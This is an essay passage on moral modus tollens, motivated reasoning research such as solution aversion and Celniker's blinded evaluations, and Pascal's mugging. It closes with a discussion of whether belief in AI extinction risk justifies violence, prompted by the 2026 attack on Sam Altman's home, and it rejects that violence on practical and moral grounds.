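
Dorr's objection to non-cognitivism is related to a problem the view already had, called the Frege-Geach problem. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, liars will suffer" is not expressing disapproval of lying, so non-cognitivists have to explain what "lying is wrong" means there, and how the sentence combines with the premise "lying is wrong" to support the conclusion that liars will suffer. Guan concludes that Dorr has not found a separate refutation of non-cognitivism but has made the Frege-Geach problem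 harder, because a solution must now also explain how an attitude can justify a belief.

Budolfson's reply seems the best of the three, but it postpones the hardest part. Schroeder suggests another reply. Ordinary wishful thinking is believing something because one wants *that very thing* to be true, as Jennifer does. Edgar disapproves of lying but may be horrified at the idea that liars will suffer for it, so his inference may be less bad than Jennifer's. Someone would still have to explain what makes hers bad.

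#### What Edgar has that the donor lacks

Dorr's example helps the defender of moral modus tollens in one way. If moral judgments are beliefs, there is no general rule against drawing a factual conclusion from a moral premise.

But Edgar's case differs from the donor's. In Edgar's first premise, the punishment depends on the wrongness of lying, and he can find out whether lying is wrong without knowing anything about the afterlife. In the shrimp case, the duty depends on the suffering. People ordinarily find out whether they have a duty to relieve suffering by first finding out whether there is any, so the donor cannot usually settle the moral question first. His biologist friend made this possible, but only because she had already investigated the animals. Lenman was probably wrong to say that all rational inferences from moral premises to facts have factual evidence behind them, but it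 is reasonable to ask for such evidence when the inference is like the donor's.

### When a moral intuition should give way

Even a verdict that doesn't depend on assumptions about shrimp may be mistaken. The philosopher Michael Huemer has considered when to trust such verdicts over an argument, partly because the economist Bryan Caplan accused him of inconsistency. In earlier work, Huemer had criticised philosophers for deducing implausible conclusions about particular cases from abstract principles. He later argued that people should stop buying meat from factory farms, since nobody should cause enormous suffering for minor benefits. Caplan said that Huemer was now making the same mistake he had criticised in others.

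In his reply on the economics site Econlib, Huemer says that specific judgments should sometimes yield to theory. Many people feel that foreign imports are harmful. Economists argue from the law of comparative advantage that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. It would be silly to reject the law because imports intuitively seem bad. In a psychology experiment, people who read a description of a woman called Linda judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and they should give up the judgment rather than the axioms of probability.

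Huemer offers three considerations for telling these cases from the bad ones. First, in the bad cases the starting principle was never evident, only vaguely plausible. His example is Hume's principle that all ideas are copies of impressions, which led Hume to conclude that we have no concept of causation. Second, some principles can be known only by generalising from particular cases, so a clear counterexample should count heavily against them. He thinks people can simply see that others are true, such as that 7 is larger than 5 or that suffering is bad in itself. Third, judgments about particular cases may be biased in a way that the general principle is not.

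These considerations count against both sides of the donor's argument. It may be evident that suffering is bad, but *m* is a much stronger claim. It implies that a parent with one dose of painkiller should give it to a stranger's child whose pain is slightly worse than their own child's. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt *m*. However, the donor's feeling that he owes shrimp nothing is the sort of judgment Huemer distrusts. He thinks people are probably biased against other species, and that self-interest and attachment to existing customs add to this bias.

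If those biases would produce the feeling whether or not the duty was real, the donor should give the feeling little weight, even as evidence against *m*. He could reasonably end up very unsure how much shrimp suffering would matter, but nothing in Huemer's advice would then justify lowering his credence that shrimp suffer.

Huemer also objects to making moral verdicts immune to argument. Caplan had suggested that people defend meat-eating badly because animal welfare is so obviously unimportant that a request for arguments confuses them. Huemer replies that any awful practice could be defended this way. Someone with only terrible arguments for slavery could say that slavery was too obviously acceptable to need better ones. A person who uses moral modus tollens should therefore be able to describe an argument that would change his verdict, just as someone who keeps asking for more evidence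 should be able to say how much would be enough.

### Drastic conclusions as a warning sign

People can also treat a drastic conclusion as a warning without claiming to know that it is false. On this statistical version of the view, arguments for extreme measures have often been wrong, so anyone who finds one convincing should suspect a mistake in their own reasoning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gave a version of this warning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He describes this as running on "corrupted hardware". Someone's belief that seizing power would help everybody is weak evidence that it would, because people in that position have tended to believe this whether or not it was true. He therefore endorses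 the paradoxical-sounding rule that, for the good of the group, people should not cheat their way into power even when doing so would benefit the group.

The rule forbids an action, and it rests mainly on doubt about the means premise, the belief that the action would achieve its goal. Imagine an army officer who believes that the president is stealing from the treasury and that a coup would stop it. Yudkowsky's warning gives him a strong reason to distrust the second belief, since he would be in charge afterwards. It may also give him reason to have someone else check his evidence about the treasury. But if bank records show that the money went to the president's brother, the danger of coups is not evidence that the records are forged, and the officer can publish them without attempting a coup.

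Yudkowsky also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would be afraid to breathe in case they used up somebody else's oxygen, and would need a rule that they should go ahead. So whether to suspect a conclusion depends on the direction of a person's bias, not on how extreme the conclusion is. An argument that a man should seize power flatters him. But self-interest is more likely to make an ordinary donor reject than accept an argument for giving most of his charity budget to shrimp, although someone who runs a shrimp charity could benefit from it.

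The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a broader resistance to arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he could not find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they disliked it. Alexander came to think that lacking this skill often protects people. He describes reading unorthodox histories of the ancient world and finding each author convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. He knew too little about the subject to spot the mistakes, so finding a theory convincing gave him almost no evidence that it was true.

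His point fits the odds formula. If a false theory would have sounded just as convincing as a true one, hearing the argument multiplies the odds by 1. A reader who thought a strange chronology of Egypt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true before reading the book should still think so afterward.

This supports keeping one's previous credence, not denying the claim. The chronology stays improbable because it was improbable to begin with. If the donor had a credence of 0.4 that shrimp suffer, he should keep it after hearing an argument he can't judge. The same applies if he hears a clever argument that shrimp *can't* suffer. People who cite Alexander's essay only against conclusions that would require sacrifices from them are using it selectively.

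Cole Wyeth, writing about AI risk, compares this sort of resistance to strange arguments to an immune system. Some strange arguments are right, though, and a reader who ignores them all will miss those. The reader can avoid this by finding someone who can judge the evidence. An Egyptologist, for example, could check the dates of Egyptian kings that Alexander could not check himself.

A bad record can be evidence that a claim is false if it is a record of how often similar claims have been false. If nine of a river gauge's ten flood warnings have been false, the town has good reason to doubt the next one. It would have the same reason if responding to the warning meant moving one parked car instead of evacuating 5,000 people. The disruption of an evacuation affects how sure the town needs to be before it acts, and may justify sending someone to look at the river, but it doesn't make a flood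 less likely.

### The penalty for claims of enormous influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule under which larger consequences make a claim less probable. He was responding to a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can name any number he likes, and if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. The puzzle resembles Pascal's wager, except that the stakes don't need to be infinite.

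Hanson proposed that claims like the stranger's should start with a much lower probability. If one person controls the fate of a million others, only one of those 1,000,001 people is in control, so someone who knows nothing else about their position should think it very unlikely that they are that person. The more people someone supposedly controls, the less likely the claim is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* states the rule as roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people.

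With this penalty, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. If he threatens to kill 10¹² people, the starting probability that he can do it is 1 in 10¹², and the expected number of people saved by paying him is 1. If he threatens 10¹⁵, it is still 1. If he then does something that is a thousand times more likely with the powers than without them, the expected number rises to about 1,000 in both cases. Anyone he stops should therefore consider the quality of his evidence and ignore the size of his threat.

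Yudkowsky examined the drawbacks of a penalty for influence in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). When a mugger offers to do a googolplex's worth of good (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), the man replies that his chance of having that great an effect is about one in a googolplex. No experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome those odds, so if he stops at that probability, he has to reject anything the mugger shows him, however amazing. With Hanson's adjustment he can take the mugger more seriously as the evidence improves, though he still ignores the number of lives. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind, but says he can't see a better starting point than a penalty for influence combined with one for complexity.

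In more ordinary cases, evidence easily overcomes the penalty. Under Hanson's rule, an engineer who controls a dam above a city of a million people starts with odds of about a million to one against having that much influence. But she has worked there for six years, she has the keys, and the river rises when she opens the gates. Someone who did not control a dam would almost never have experiences like these, so she can be confident that she controls one.

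Hanson's penalty comes from counting people, not from disliking the result. This distinguishes it from the inverted inference, although both lower a claim's probability because of what would follow if the claim were true. The penalty is the same whether the engineer could save the city or drown it, and whether her responsibility delights or terrifies her.

The penalty also applies to a narrower claim than people might suppose. It applies to the claim that *my* five dollars will stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, but not to the claim that the asteroid will hit, because an impact would affect billions of people without giving anyone unusual influence over them. In the donor's case, the penalty could be a reason to doubt that a small gift would spare a vast number of animals, which is part of the means premise. He can check this by asking the charity how many farms changed their methods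 and what the changes cost. If the charity turns out to have exaggerated, he should lower *e* and perhaps keep his money, but his credence that shrimp suffer should stay the same.

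## Whether people reject facts because of what the facts would require

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a factual claim by the actions it would justify. They kept the claim the same and changed the action that would follow from it. In the best-known experiment, more than twice as many Republicans accepted a forecast of global warming when it came with a free-market remedy as when it came with taxes or regulation. The usual explanation is that people doubt facts whose consequences they dislike. Some people probably do this some of the time, but it is hard to prove because someone who only wants the truth can often give the same answers.

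### How a wish can affect a belief

People can't usually believe something just by wanting to. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But what they want influences which memories they search for and which rules of inference they apply. Because they don't notice this, they feel objective, although a different wish might have led them to argue just as sincerely for the opposite view.

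Some of Kunda's evidence comes from experiments that changed what people wanted to believe about themselves. She and two colleagues selected extraverts and introverts, then persuaded some people in each group that extraversion was an advantage and others that introversion was. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they thought was the advantage. In a similar study by other researchers, people who came to believe that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported having brushed less often recently than people who came to believe it was good.

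Clifford's shipowner fits this account well. He could point to his ship's record of safe voyages as a reason to think it was sound. If it had been half under water in the harbour, he would have had to admit that it was unsound, however much the repairs cost.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how much evidence people demand before they accept a conclusion. In two of their experiments, participants took what they thought was a medical test. Compared with participants who got a favourable result, those who got an unfavourable one took longer to decide that the test was complete, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate. Checking a worrying result is sensible, but people who check only worrying results will miss errors in the reassuring ones.

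Kunda stresses the kind of argument people construct, while Ditto stresses how hard they look for flaws. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that both could be right. In their review, they find the clearest evidence of bias in how people evaluate information once they have it. The evidence of bias in memory is weaker. People remember agreeable information slightly better on average, but the results vary a lot between studies.

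A bias in memory or reading habits is also hard to define. A man who admires a politician might forget a scandal, or he might remember every detail so that he can defend her. Someone who reads only newspapers he agrees with may be protecting his opinions, but so may someone who reads ones he disagrees with to find mistakes in them. If researchers count both patterns as motivated reasoning, almost any result will confirm the theory.

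### Changing the remedy for climate change

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University studied solution aversion, their term for doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) described this as a new name for an old phenomenon in climate politics. The attempt to produce it in an experiment was new.

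*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one of the climate experiments, self-identified Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees by the end of the century and evaluated a proposed solution, which differed between groups. When the solution emphasised taxes or government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans said they believed the statement about temperatures. When it emphasised free-market approaches such as green technology, 55 per cent did. Democrats' belief did not change with the solution.

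A gap of 33 percentage points is large for such a small change in the text, especially since both versions contained the same forecast. In *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell told Duke Today that a proposed solution should not logically influence belief in the problem, but that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

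A Republican who dislikes regulation could argue that regulation will not slow the warming much, which rejects the means premise, or that it costs too much, which rejects the moral premise. If Campbell and Kay are right, some people doubt the forecast instead, even though it may be the best-supported of the three premises.

Dislike of regulation can't fully explain Republican scepticism, though, because nearly half of the Republicans still did not say they believed the forecast when the remedy was one Republicans tend to like. Campbell and Kay say only that Republican scepticism "may be partly attributable" to a conflict between people's values and the most popular solutions.

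#### Guns and burglars

If solution aversion is a general human tendency, liberals should show it too. Campbell and Kay tested this with "intruder violence", meaning violence by criminals who break into homes. According to *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), an opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News, liberals expressed much more concern about this violence after hearing that gun control would reduce it than after hearing that gun control would increase it.

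This result is harder to interpret than the one on climate. People can be concerned about a problem without believing that it is common, and it can be reasonable to care more about a problem that one's preferred policy would solve. The experiment also changed the means premise, by varying what the text said gun control would do. A liberal who already had good evidence that gun control reduces violence might distrust a text that claimed the opposite, including what it said about break-ins, and so give the same answers without wanting burglars to be rare.

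Other research suggests that people in both parties show bias. *At least bias is bipartisan*, a 2019 paper by Ditto and his colleagues, reanalysed 51 experiments on partisan bias. But those experiments generally tested how people judge political information that supports or challenges their side, and did not test whether changing the proposed remedy changes people's belief in the problem.

Hutmacher and colleagues say that researchers have repeatedly found the basic effect of motivated reasoning across different topics, designs and measures, although they also call for more systematic attempts to replicate the field's core findings. These findings make solution aversion more plausible, but they do not confirm the 33-point gap, which would require another study that varies the remedy and gets a similar result.

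### How moral judgments affect factual beliefs

In *What Dilemma?*, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) found a closely related tendency. The more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This held for both invented dilemmas and real controversies. For example, someone who thinks executing murderers is wrong even if it deters murder will often also believe that it fails to deter murder.

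Part of this pattern may arise because people come to oppose a policy after learning that it doesn't work. So Liu and Ditto also gave people essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about its costs or benefits, but reading them changed what people believed about both.

In the terms used for the Birmingham case, a change in the moral premise had altered the means premise. This makes moral life easier, because if torture is both wrong and useless, nobody has to decide whether to give up useful information to avoid torturing someone. But a person who always finds that wrong actions are also useless should be suspicious of those findings, since there is no obvious reason why the two should always go together.

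#### People who approve of their own bias

Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo found exceptions to Kunda's assumption that people want to see themselves as objective. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), they asked participants to judge other people's beliefs in everyday situations, such as having a friend who may have committed a crime. Participants thought that morally good beliefs needed less evidence than morally bad ones. Some also treated a belief's moral value as a justification in its own right, and said that a person ought to believe something the evidence did not support.

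So ordinary people seem to find both moral encroachment and something like Rinard's view natural. That doesn't show that either view is correct, but it suggests that evidentialists are not simply describing common sense.

Cusimano and Lombrozo's *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023) examined how people judge their own beliefs. Participants endorsed some morally desirable claims while admitting they lacked evidence for them. They recognised that morality had influenced their judgment but still rated their reasoning as ideal.

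Telling people that they are biased won't help much if they already know it. But they are not necessarily judging the claim by the actions it would justify, either. A woman who says "I believe he's innocent because he's my friend" may mean that she owes him her trust, not that their friendship is evidence of where he was on the night of the crime. She goes wrong if she presents her loyalty as such evidence to the police.

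#### Overestimating the harm of findings

People can also misjudge how others will react to a fact. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023), Cory Clark and colleagues asked American adults to predict how other people would react to controversial findings in behavioural science. Participants overestimated how many would react harmfully and underestimated how many would react helpfully, even when accurate predictions earned them money.

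Clark's results bear on Quinn's argument that publishing the true number of rescued puppies would do harm. That argument depends on a forecast, and the results suggest that such forecasts tend to be too gloomy. However, the comparison relies on people's reports of their own reactions, and some may be unwilling to admit to the uglier ones. And a finding can do a lot of damage even if only a few people misuse it. Clark's results are a reason to look for evidence of harm before suppressing a finding, but they don't show that publishing is always safe.

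### The objection from prior beliefs

Critics of this research argue that people may reject unwelcome information because it conflicts with what they already believe, not because they dislike it. Kunda acknowledged in 1990 that psychologists had been making this objection since the 1970s. A student who blames a failed exam on a bad night's sleep may be protecting his pride, or he may have passed every earlier exam and so have good reason to think something unusual happened.

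Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to politics. They argue that researchers often can't conclude from the field's standard experimental designs that a political motive caused the result, because people tend to already believe what they want to be true. Someone who supports the death penalty, for example, usually also thinks that it deters murder, so a study finding that it doesn't will be both unwelcome and surprising to him.

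An example shows how much difference surprise alone can make. Suppose half of all studies on the death penalty are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that finds no deterrent effect.

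Out of 100 such studies, 50 would be sound, and Anna expects 10 of those to find no deterrence. Of the 50 flawed studies, 25 would find no deterrence by luck. So 35 studies would report this result, and Anna's credence that this one is sound should be 10/35, or about 29 per cent. Ben expects 40 of the sound studies to find no deterrence, so his credence should be 40/65, or about 62 per cent.

Anna now rates the study much lower than Ben does, although they read the same pages and neither cares which answer is true. An experimenter who knew only that she supported the death penalty and he opposed it could easily mistake their disagreement for motivated reasoning.

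#### Two common designs that do not escape it

Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, explains why two popular kinds of experiment have this problem. In a "party cue" experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, but some are told that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do. People usually like the policy more when their own party supports it. This may be blind loyalty, but a voter who thinks her party is usually right can reasonably treat its support as evidence that a complicated welfare bill is good.

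In an "outcome switching" experiment, everyone reads about a study with the same method, but different people see different results. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran a famous early version in 1979, using studies of capital punishment. People tend to rate the method more highly when the result suits them. But Anna and Ben would do the same. Random assignment makes the groups who see each result similar on average, but it doesn't give death-penalty supporters and opponents the same starting beliefs.

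The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath reach a similar conclusion about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that the evidence fits two theories equally well. The first is that people reject information because it contradicts what they want to keep believing. The second is that people are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. The same difficulty affects research on many other subjects, including whether eating meat changes what people believe about animals' minds.

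#### How far the objection applies to solution aversion

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment handles prior beliefs better than these designs do. The key comparison is between Republicans who read about regulation and Republicans who read about green technology. If the researchers assigned them to the two versions at random, both groups should have had similar beliefs about the climate beforehand, so those beliefs cannot explain the gap.

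But participants may have treated the remedy as evidence of the author's motives. A reader who sees a forecast of warming next to a call for new taxes may guess that the author wants those taxes and would have forecast warming whatever the evidence. If the same forecast comes with praise for free markets, the reader may think the author had no political reason to exaggerate.

Suppose his credence in the forecast starts at 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3. If he thinks a supporter of regulation would make the forecast whether or not it was true, hearing it from one should not change his credence. If he thinks a free-market enthusiast would be four times as likely to endorse the forecast if it were true as if it were false, hearing it from one should raise the odds to 4 to 3 and his credence to about 0.57. He may be wrong about who would exaggerate, but he is using the remedy to judge how far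 to trust the speaker, as one might discount a shipwright's advice to overhaul a ship because he earns his living from overhauls.

The form of the question could also matter. Two Republicans could both think the warming is 60% likely but give opposite answers when asked whether they believe it, because one had just read about a tax and wanted stronger evidence before saying yes. Inductive risk would then affect what people are willing to say without changing how likely they think the warming is.

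A similar reply applies to Kunda's experiments on personality. An experimenter who changes which answer people want to be true often changes their evidence too. For example, if students who know they are academically successful hear that introverts do better academically, they have some reason to conclude that they are more introverted than they had thought.

#### Where the prior beliefs came from

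The objection also has a weakness. If Anna believes that the death penalty works because she has always read the studies that support it and avoided the others, her surprise at the new study is a result of her wishes. Her response to that study may be reasonable given what she already believes, but the whole process that led to it is not.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a dispute about how to judge such cases. On one view, people should weigh new evidence against what they have already learned, so it is rational to be more critical of a result that conflicts with it. On the other, people should judge a study's quality by its methods, regardless of the result. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that experiments can show which approach people take, but not which they should take.

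Each view seems right for a different question. The result is irrelevant to whether the study included enough cases, which Anna can check by looking at the number. But a very surprising result is a legitimate clue that somebody made a mistake not visible on the page. A survey that finds that 90 per cent of people are left-handed has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if its methods look fine.

### Judging a study before seeing its result

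Celniker's solution was to have one group of participants rate the quality of a study's method before learning its result, so that neither their hopes nor their expectations about the result could affect their ratings. The other group rated the method after learning the result. His 2022 dissertation and Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) both report on the four experiments, which had a total of 4,010 participants. In the experiments on policy, participants also said beforehand whether they supported the policy and whether they thought it worked.

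In every experiment, participants who knew a study's result rated it differently from people with similar views who didn't know the result. Most of the difference came from participants rating unwelcome studies more harshly rather than rating welcome ones more favorably. This fits Ditto and Lopez's finding that people look harder for faults in a test when its result is bad news for them.

People judge a study's method differently when its result is hidden, so the result affects their judgment. As the example of Anna and Ben shows, this alone isn't enough to tell whether people's wishes are responsible. The stronger evidence is that preferences and prior beliefs had separate effects. Among people equally convinced that a policy worked, those who supported it judged the studies differently from those who didn't.

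The most informative participants in such an experiment are people whose hopes and expectations conflict. For example, a woman might oppose the death penalty on principle but think that it probably deters murder. She would expect a study to find deterrence but hope that it didn't. If she judges the study's methods more harshly after learning that it found deterrence, surprise can't be the reason. Liu and Ditto's work suggests that people like her are uncommon, because most people who think a policy is wrong also come to think that it doesn't work.

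That makes it difficult to separate the two influences with statistics. Any questionnaire measures prior beliefs imperfectly. If two people both tick "probably works", the one who supports the policy may still be a little more confident that it does, and the analysis will attribute some of that extra confidence to wanting the policy. Hutmacher and colleagues also point out that people may hold a belief because of what they want, or want something because of what they believe. They call this sort of design a first step in the right direction, and it provides the best evidence so far that wishes play some part.

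Another approach is to give people a task with a right answer. McKenna and Dunning (2024) asked 2,799 people across three studies to interpret numerical data about the effects of gun control. In the first two studies, people reached the correct conclusion more often when the data agreed with their politics. McKenna and Dunning had set out to test whether people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively to reach the answers they prefer, but they came to favour a different explanation.

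The numbers in a table support one conclusion whatever anyone believed beforehand, so a wrong answer here is a mistake, but not necessarily a motivated one. A person who expects gun control to work may glance at the table, think it shows what he expected, and stop there. If it seems to show the opposite, he may look again and notice that he misread it. Someone with the same expectation but no feelings about guns would do the same.

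People can still accept unwelcome facts. Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* reports two survey experiments in which evidence persuaded partisans whether or not it suited their side, as long as nothing in the context had provoked them emotionally. Evidence was less persuasive in hostile settings. If Kim is right, a Republican might accept a forecast of warming from a neutral source but resist it when an opponent uses it to attack him.

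### An experiment that would settle it

The table lists the main designs, with the explanation each leaves open for someone who thinks that wishes play no part.

| Design | What differs between groups | Explanation that does not involve wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Party cue | Which party supports a policy | People treat the party's support as evidence about the policy |
| Outcome switching | What a study found | The result surprises one side more than the other |
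| Changing the remedy (Campbell and Kay) | Which solution comes with the claim | The solution is a clue to who is making the claim and why |
| Hiding the result (Celniker and Ditto) | Whether people know the result when they judge the method | The questionnaire missed some differences in prior belief |

A better experiment would change what people want without telling them anything new about the facts. For example, researchers could choose the consequence by lottery in front of the participants.

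Suppose researchers show everyone the same evidence, from the same source, about burglaries in a county. They ask each person how likely it is that the county will record more than 5,000 burglaries next year. Before participants answer, the researchers promise to give $10,000 to a political campaign if the number exceeds 5,000. A computer then randomly picks either a campaign for stricter gun laws or one for looser gun laws.

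A liberal who draws the campaign for looser laws has a reason to hope for fewer burglaries, and one who draws the other campaign has a reason to hope for more. Each campaign is equally likely to be drawn however many burglaries there are next year, so the odds formula multiplies everyone's odds by 1. People with different prior beliefs will still give different answers, but liberals' average answer should be the same whichever campaign they draw, and so should conservatives'. If each side gives a lower figure when the money would go to its opponents, neither prior beliefs nor guesses about the source can explain the difference.

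This is similar to randomly assigning people to be either Clifford's shipowner or the repair yard, then showing them all the same hull.

Asking participants how likely a claim is, instead of whether it is true, avoids shifting thresholds. The researchers could also pay half of the participants for accuracy, since official figures will eventually show who was right. Kunda describes experiments in which a reason to be accurate reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the information, so the researchers should announce the payment at the start. If the gap is smaller among the paid participants, some of the unpaid ones may have been using their answers to express a political opinion, or the payment may have made people think more carefully.

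The experiment would also need many participants. If Campbell and Kay's percentages had come from 30 Republicans in each group, the true gap could plausibly have been from about 10 to 56 points. With 300 in each group, the range would be about 26 to 40 points. A much smaller effect could still matter in politics, but measuring it well would take thousands of participants.

If the experiment found no gap, participants might simply not have cared much about the $10,000, so the researchers should ask how pleased or annoyed each donation would make them. The lottery also links the burglaries to the donation artificially, whereas a forecast of warming is itself part of the argument for a carbon tax. A second version could use a real policy argument and tell participants beforehand that the computer is choosing which of two remedies each of them reads about.

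Either version could include a group that answers before the draw. Comparing the other answers with this group's would show whether an unwelcome consequence lowers people's confidence in the claim or a welcome one raises it. Most of the bias in Celniker's experiments came from people judging unwelcome results harshly, so the larger change should be among those who draw the consequence they dislike.

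## Arguments about AI risk

Some researchers and campaigners believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could kill everyone on Earth. If true, this claim might justify strict regulation, an international ban or, according to some critics, violence. Arguments about whether the danger is real often turn into arguments about these responses.

### "If you really believed it, you would be violent"

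In April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured and that local and federal prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man. Police also arrested two other people after a second incident at the house that weekend. In May the 20-year-old pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. He had written of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The writers below who discuss these attacks all condemn them, whichever side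 they take on AI.

Cole Wyeth has encountered the argument, roughly, that anyone who really believed AI might cause human extinction would turn to violence, and that AI therefore will not cause extinction. He finds this infuriating because he does believe it and isn't violent. When he offers himself as a counterexample, the conversation turns to whether he is lying about his beliefs.

Even if the conditional premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. Wyeth's peaceful behaviour would show that he doesn't believe in the danger, but AI could still cause extinction.

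To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument has to start from what would be right, not from what Wyeth would do. The argument is then that if AI threatened everyone, violence would be justified, and since violence isn't justified, AI doesn't threaten everyone. This is moral modus tollens. Its first premise has two unstated assumptions, a means premise (that unlawful violence would reduce the danger) and a moral premise (that it would be a permissible way to do so). Most people find both far easier to doubt than the danger. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that AI threatens everyone and 0.05 in each unstated premise. By the formula from the shrimp example, being certain that violence is unjustified should lower their credence in the threat from 0.2 to 0.1996.

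### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the argument soon after the attacks, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He mocks it as an appeal to consequences. If no true claim could ever serve as an argument for violence, he says, the laws of physics would have to check every situation in advance to ensure that nobody could use it to argue for violence.

He also points out that the resulting knowledge would be odd. A person who reasons this way learns that either nothing can be more intelligent than a human brain or all the problems of controlling such a thing are easy, but has no idea which. An engineer who had discovered that superintelligence was safe could explain what made it safe.

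Yudkowsky then denies the means premise. He argues that a halt to superintelligence has to work everywhere, because an AI built in one country could kill people in all the others. Stopping one company or one researcher would not achieve that, because other companies would buy the chips and somebody else would make the discovery a few months later. Preventing one coal power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, he says, but ending 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

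He adds that movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, at least in states with working police, and that violent ones lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

On this argument, a person's certainty about the danger makes no difference. Yudkowsky asks how certain parents would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. The drug inspector's formula leads to the same conclusion. If an action prevents no harm, M is zero, so the threshold F / (F + M) is 1, and no credence can exceed it.

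A contributor to an AI safety forum agrees that violence would not work but calls killing puppies to cure a child a poor comparison, because it is much more plausible that attacks would slow AI down by frightening researchers. This is a fair criticism. How easily companies can replace people is an empirical question, and the answer might differ in another industry, so anyone who opposes violence only because it is futile has to keep checking that it is.

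An objection to the moral premise is more secure, because people who think it wrong to attack others for their work don't need to know how many replacements a company could find. Yudkowsky mentions that people on his side may have morals too, but only briefly, because he expects some readers to find this unconvincing.

### Whether enormous stakes remove every limit

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion article written just after the attacks, argues that people who judge actions by their total benefit and harm must accept more extreme responses to larger harms. It grants that leaders of the movement have condemned the violence, but says they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action", and asks what they would do if democratic methods failed.

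This argument is better than the one Wyeth met, because its conclusion isn't that the danger is unreal. It also shows why it isn't enough to say that violence would *probably* achieve nothing. With eight billion people alive, an attack that raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, and someone who only counted lives would have to take that seriously.

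But if the attack lowered the chance of survival by one in a million, perhaps by discrediting people who were close to agreeing on a treaty, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Enormous stakes magnify an action's expected harms as well as its expected benefits. Yudkowsky thinks violence has already harmed his cause. If he is right, a larger danger strengthens the case against violence.

Many people will still be uneasy about anyone whose restraint depends on such an estimate. Like the medical student who heard the argument for killing a healthy visitor, they can doubt that only the totals matter. That doubt would be a reason to reject a moral theory, but it would not change the probability of extinction.

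The word "violence" also causes confusion in this debate because it can mean either force used by governments or attacks by individuals. Yudkowsky favours a treaty against building superintelligence, backed in the last resort by military action against a country that defied it. He distinguishes this kind of force, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying the law, from attacks by individuals, which they can't.

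*Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* is a debate recorded a few days after the attacks. Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, argued with John Alioto, an AI engineer who regards Yudkowsky's treaty proposal as a call for violence. Near the end, Shapira described a view he attributed to Sarah Haider, that anyone with a high estimate of the chance of doom would naturally call for violence or at least condone it. Alioto called this an "absolutely valid argument", but categorically rejected it when Shapira explained that it meant condoning things like the attack on Altman's home.

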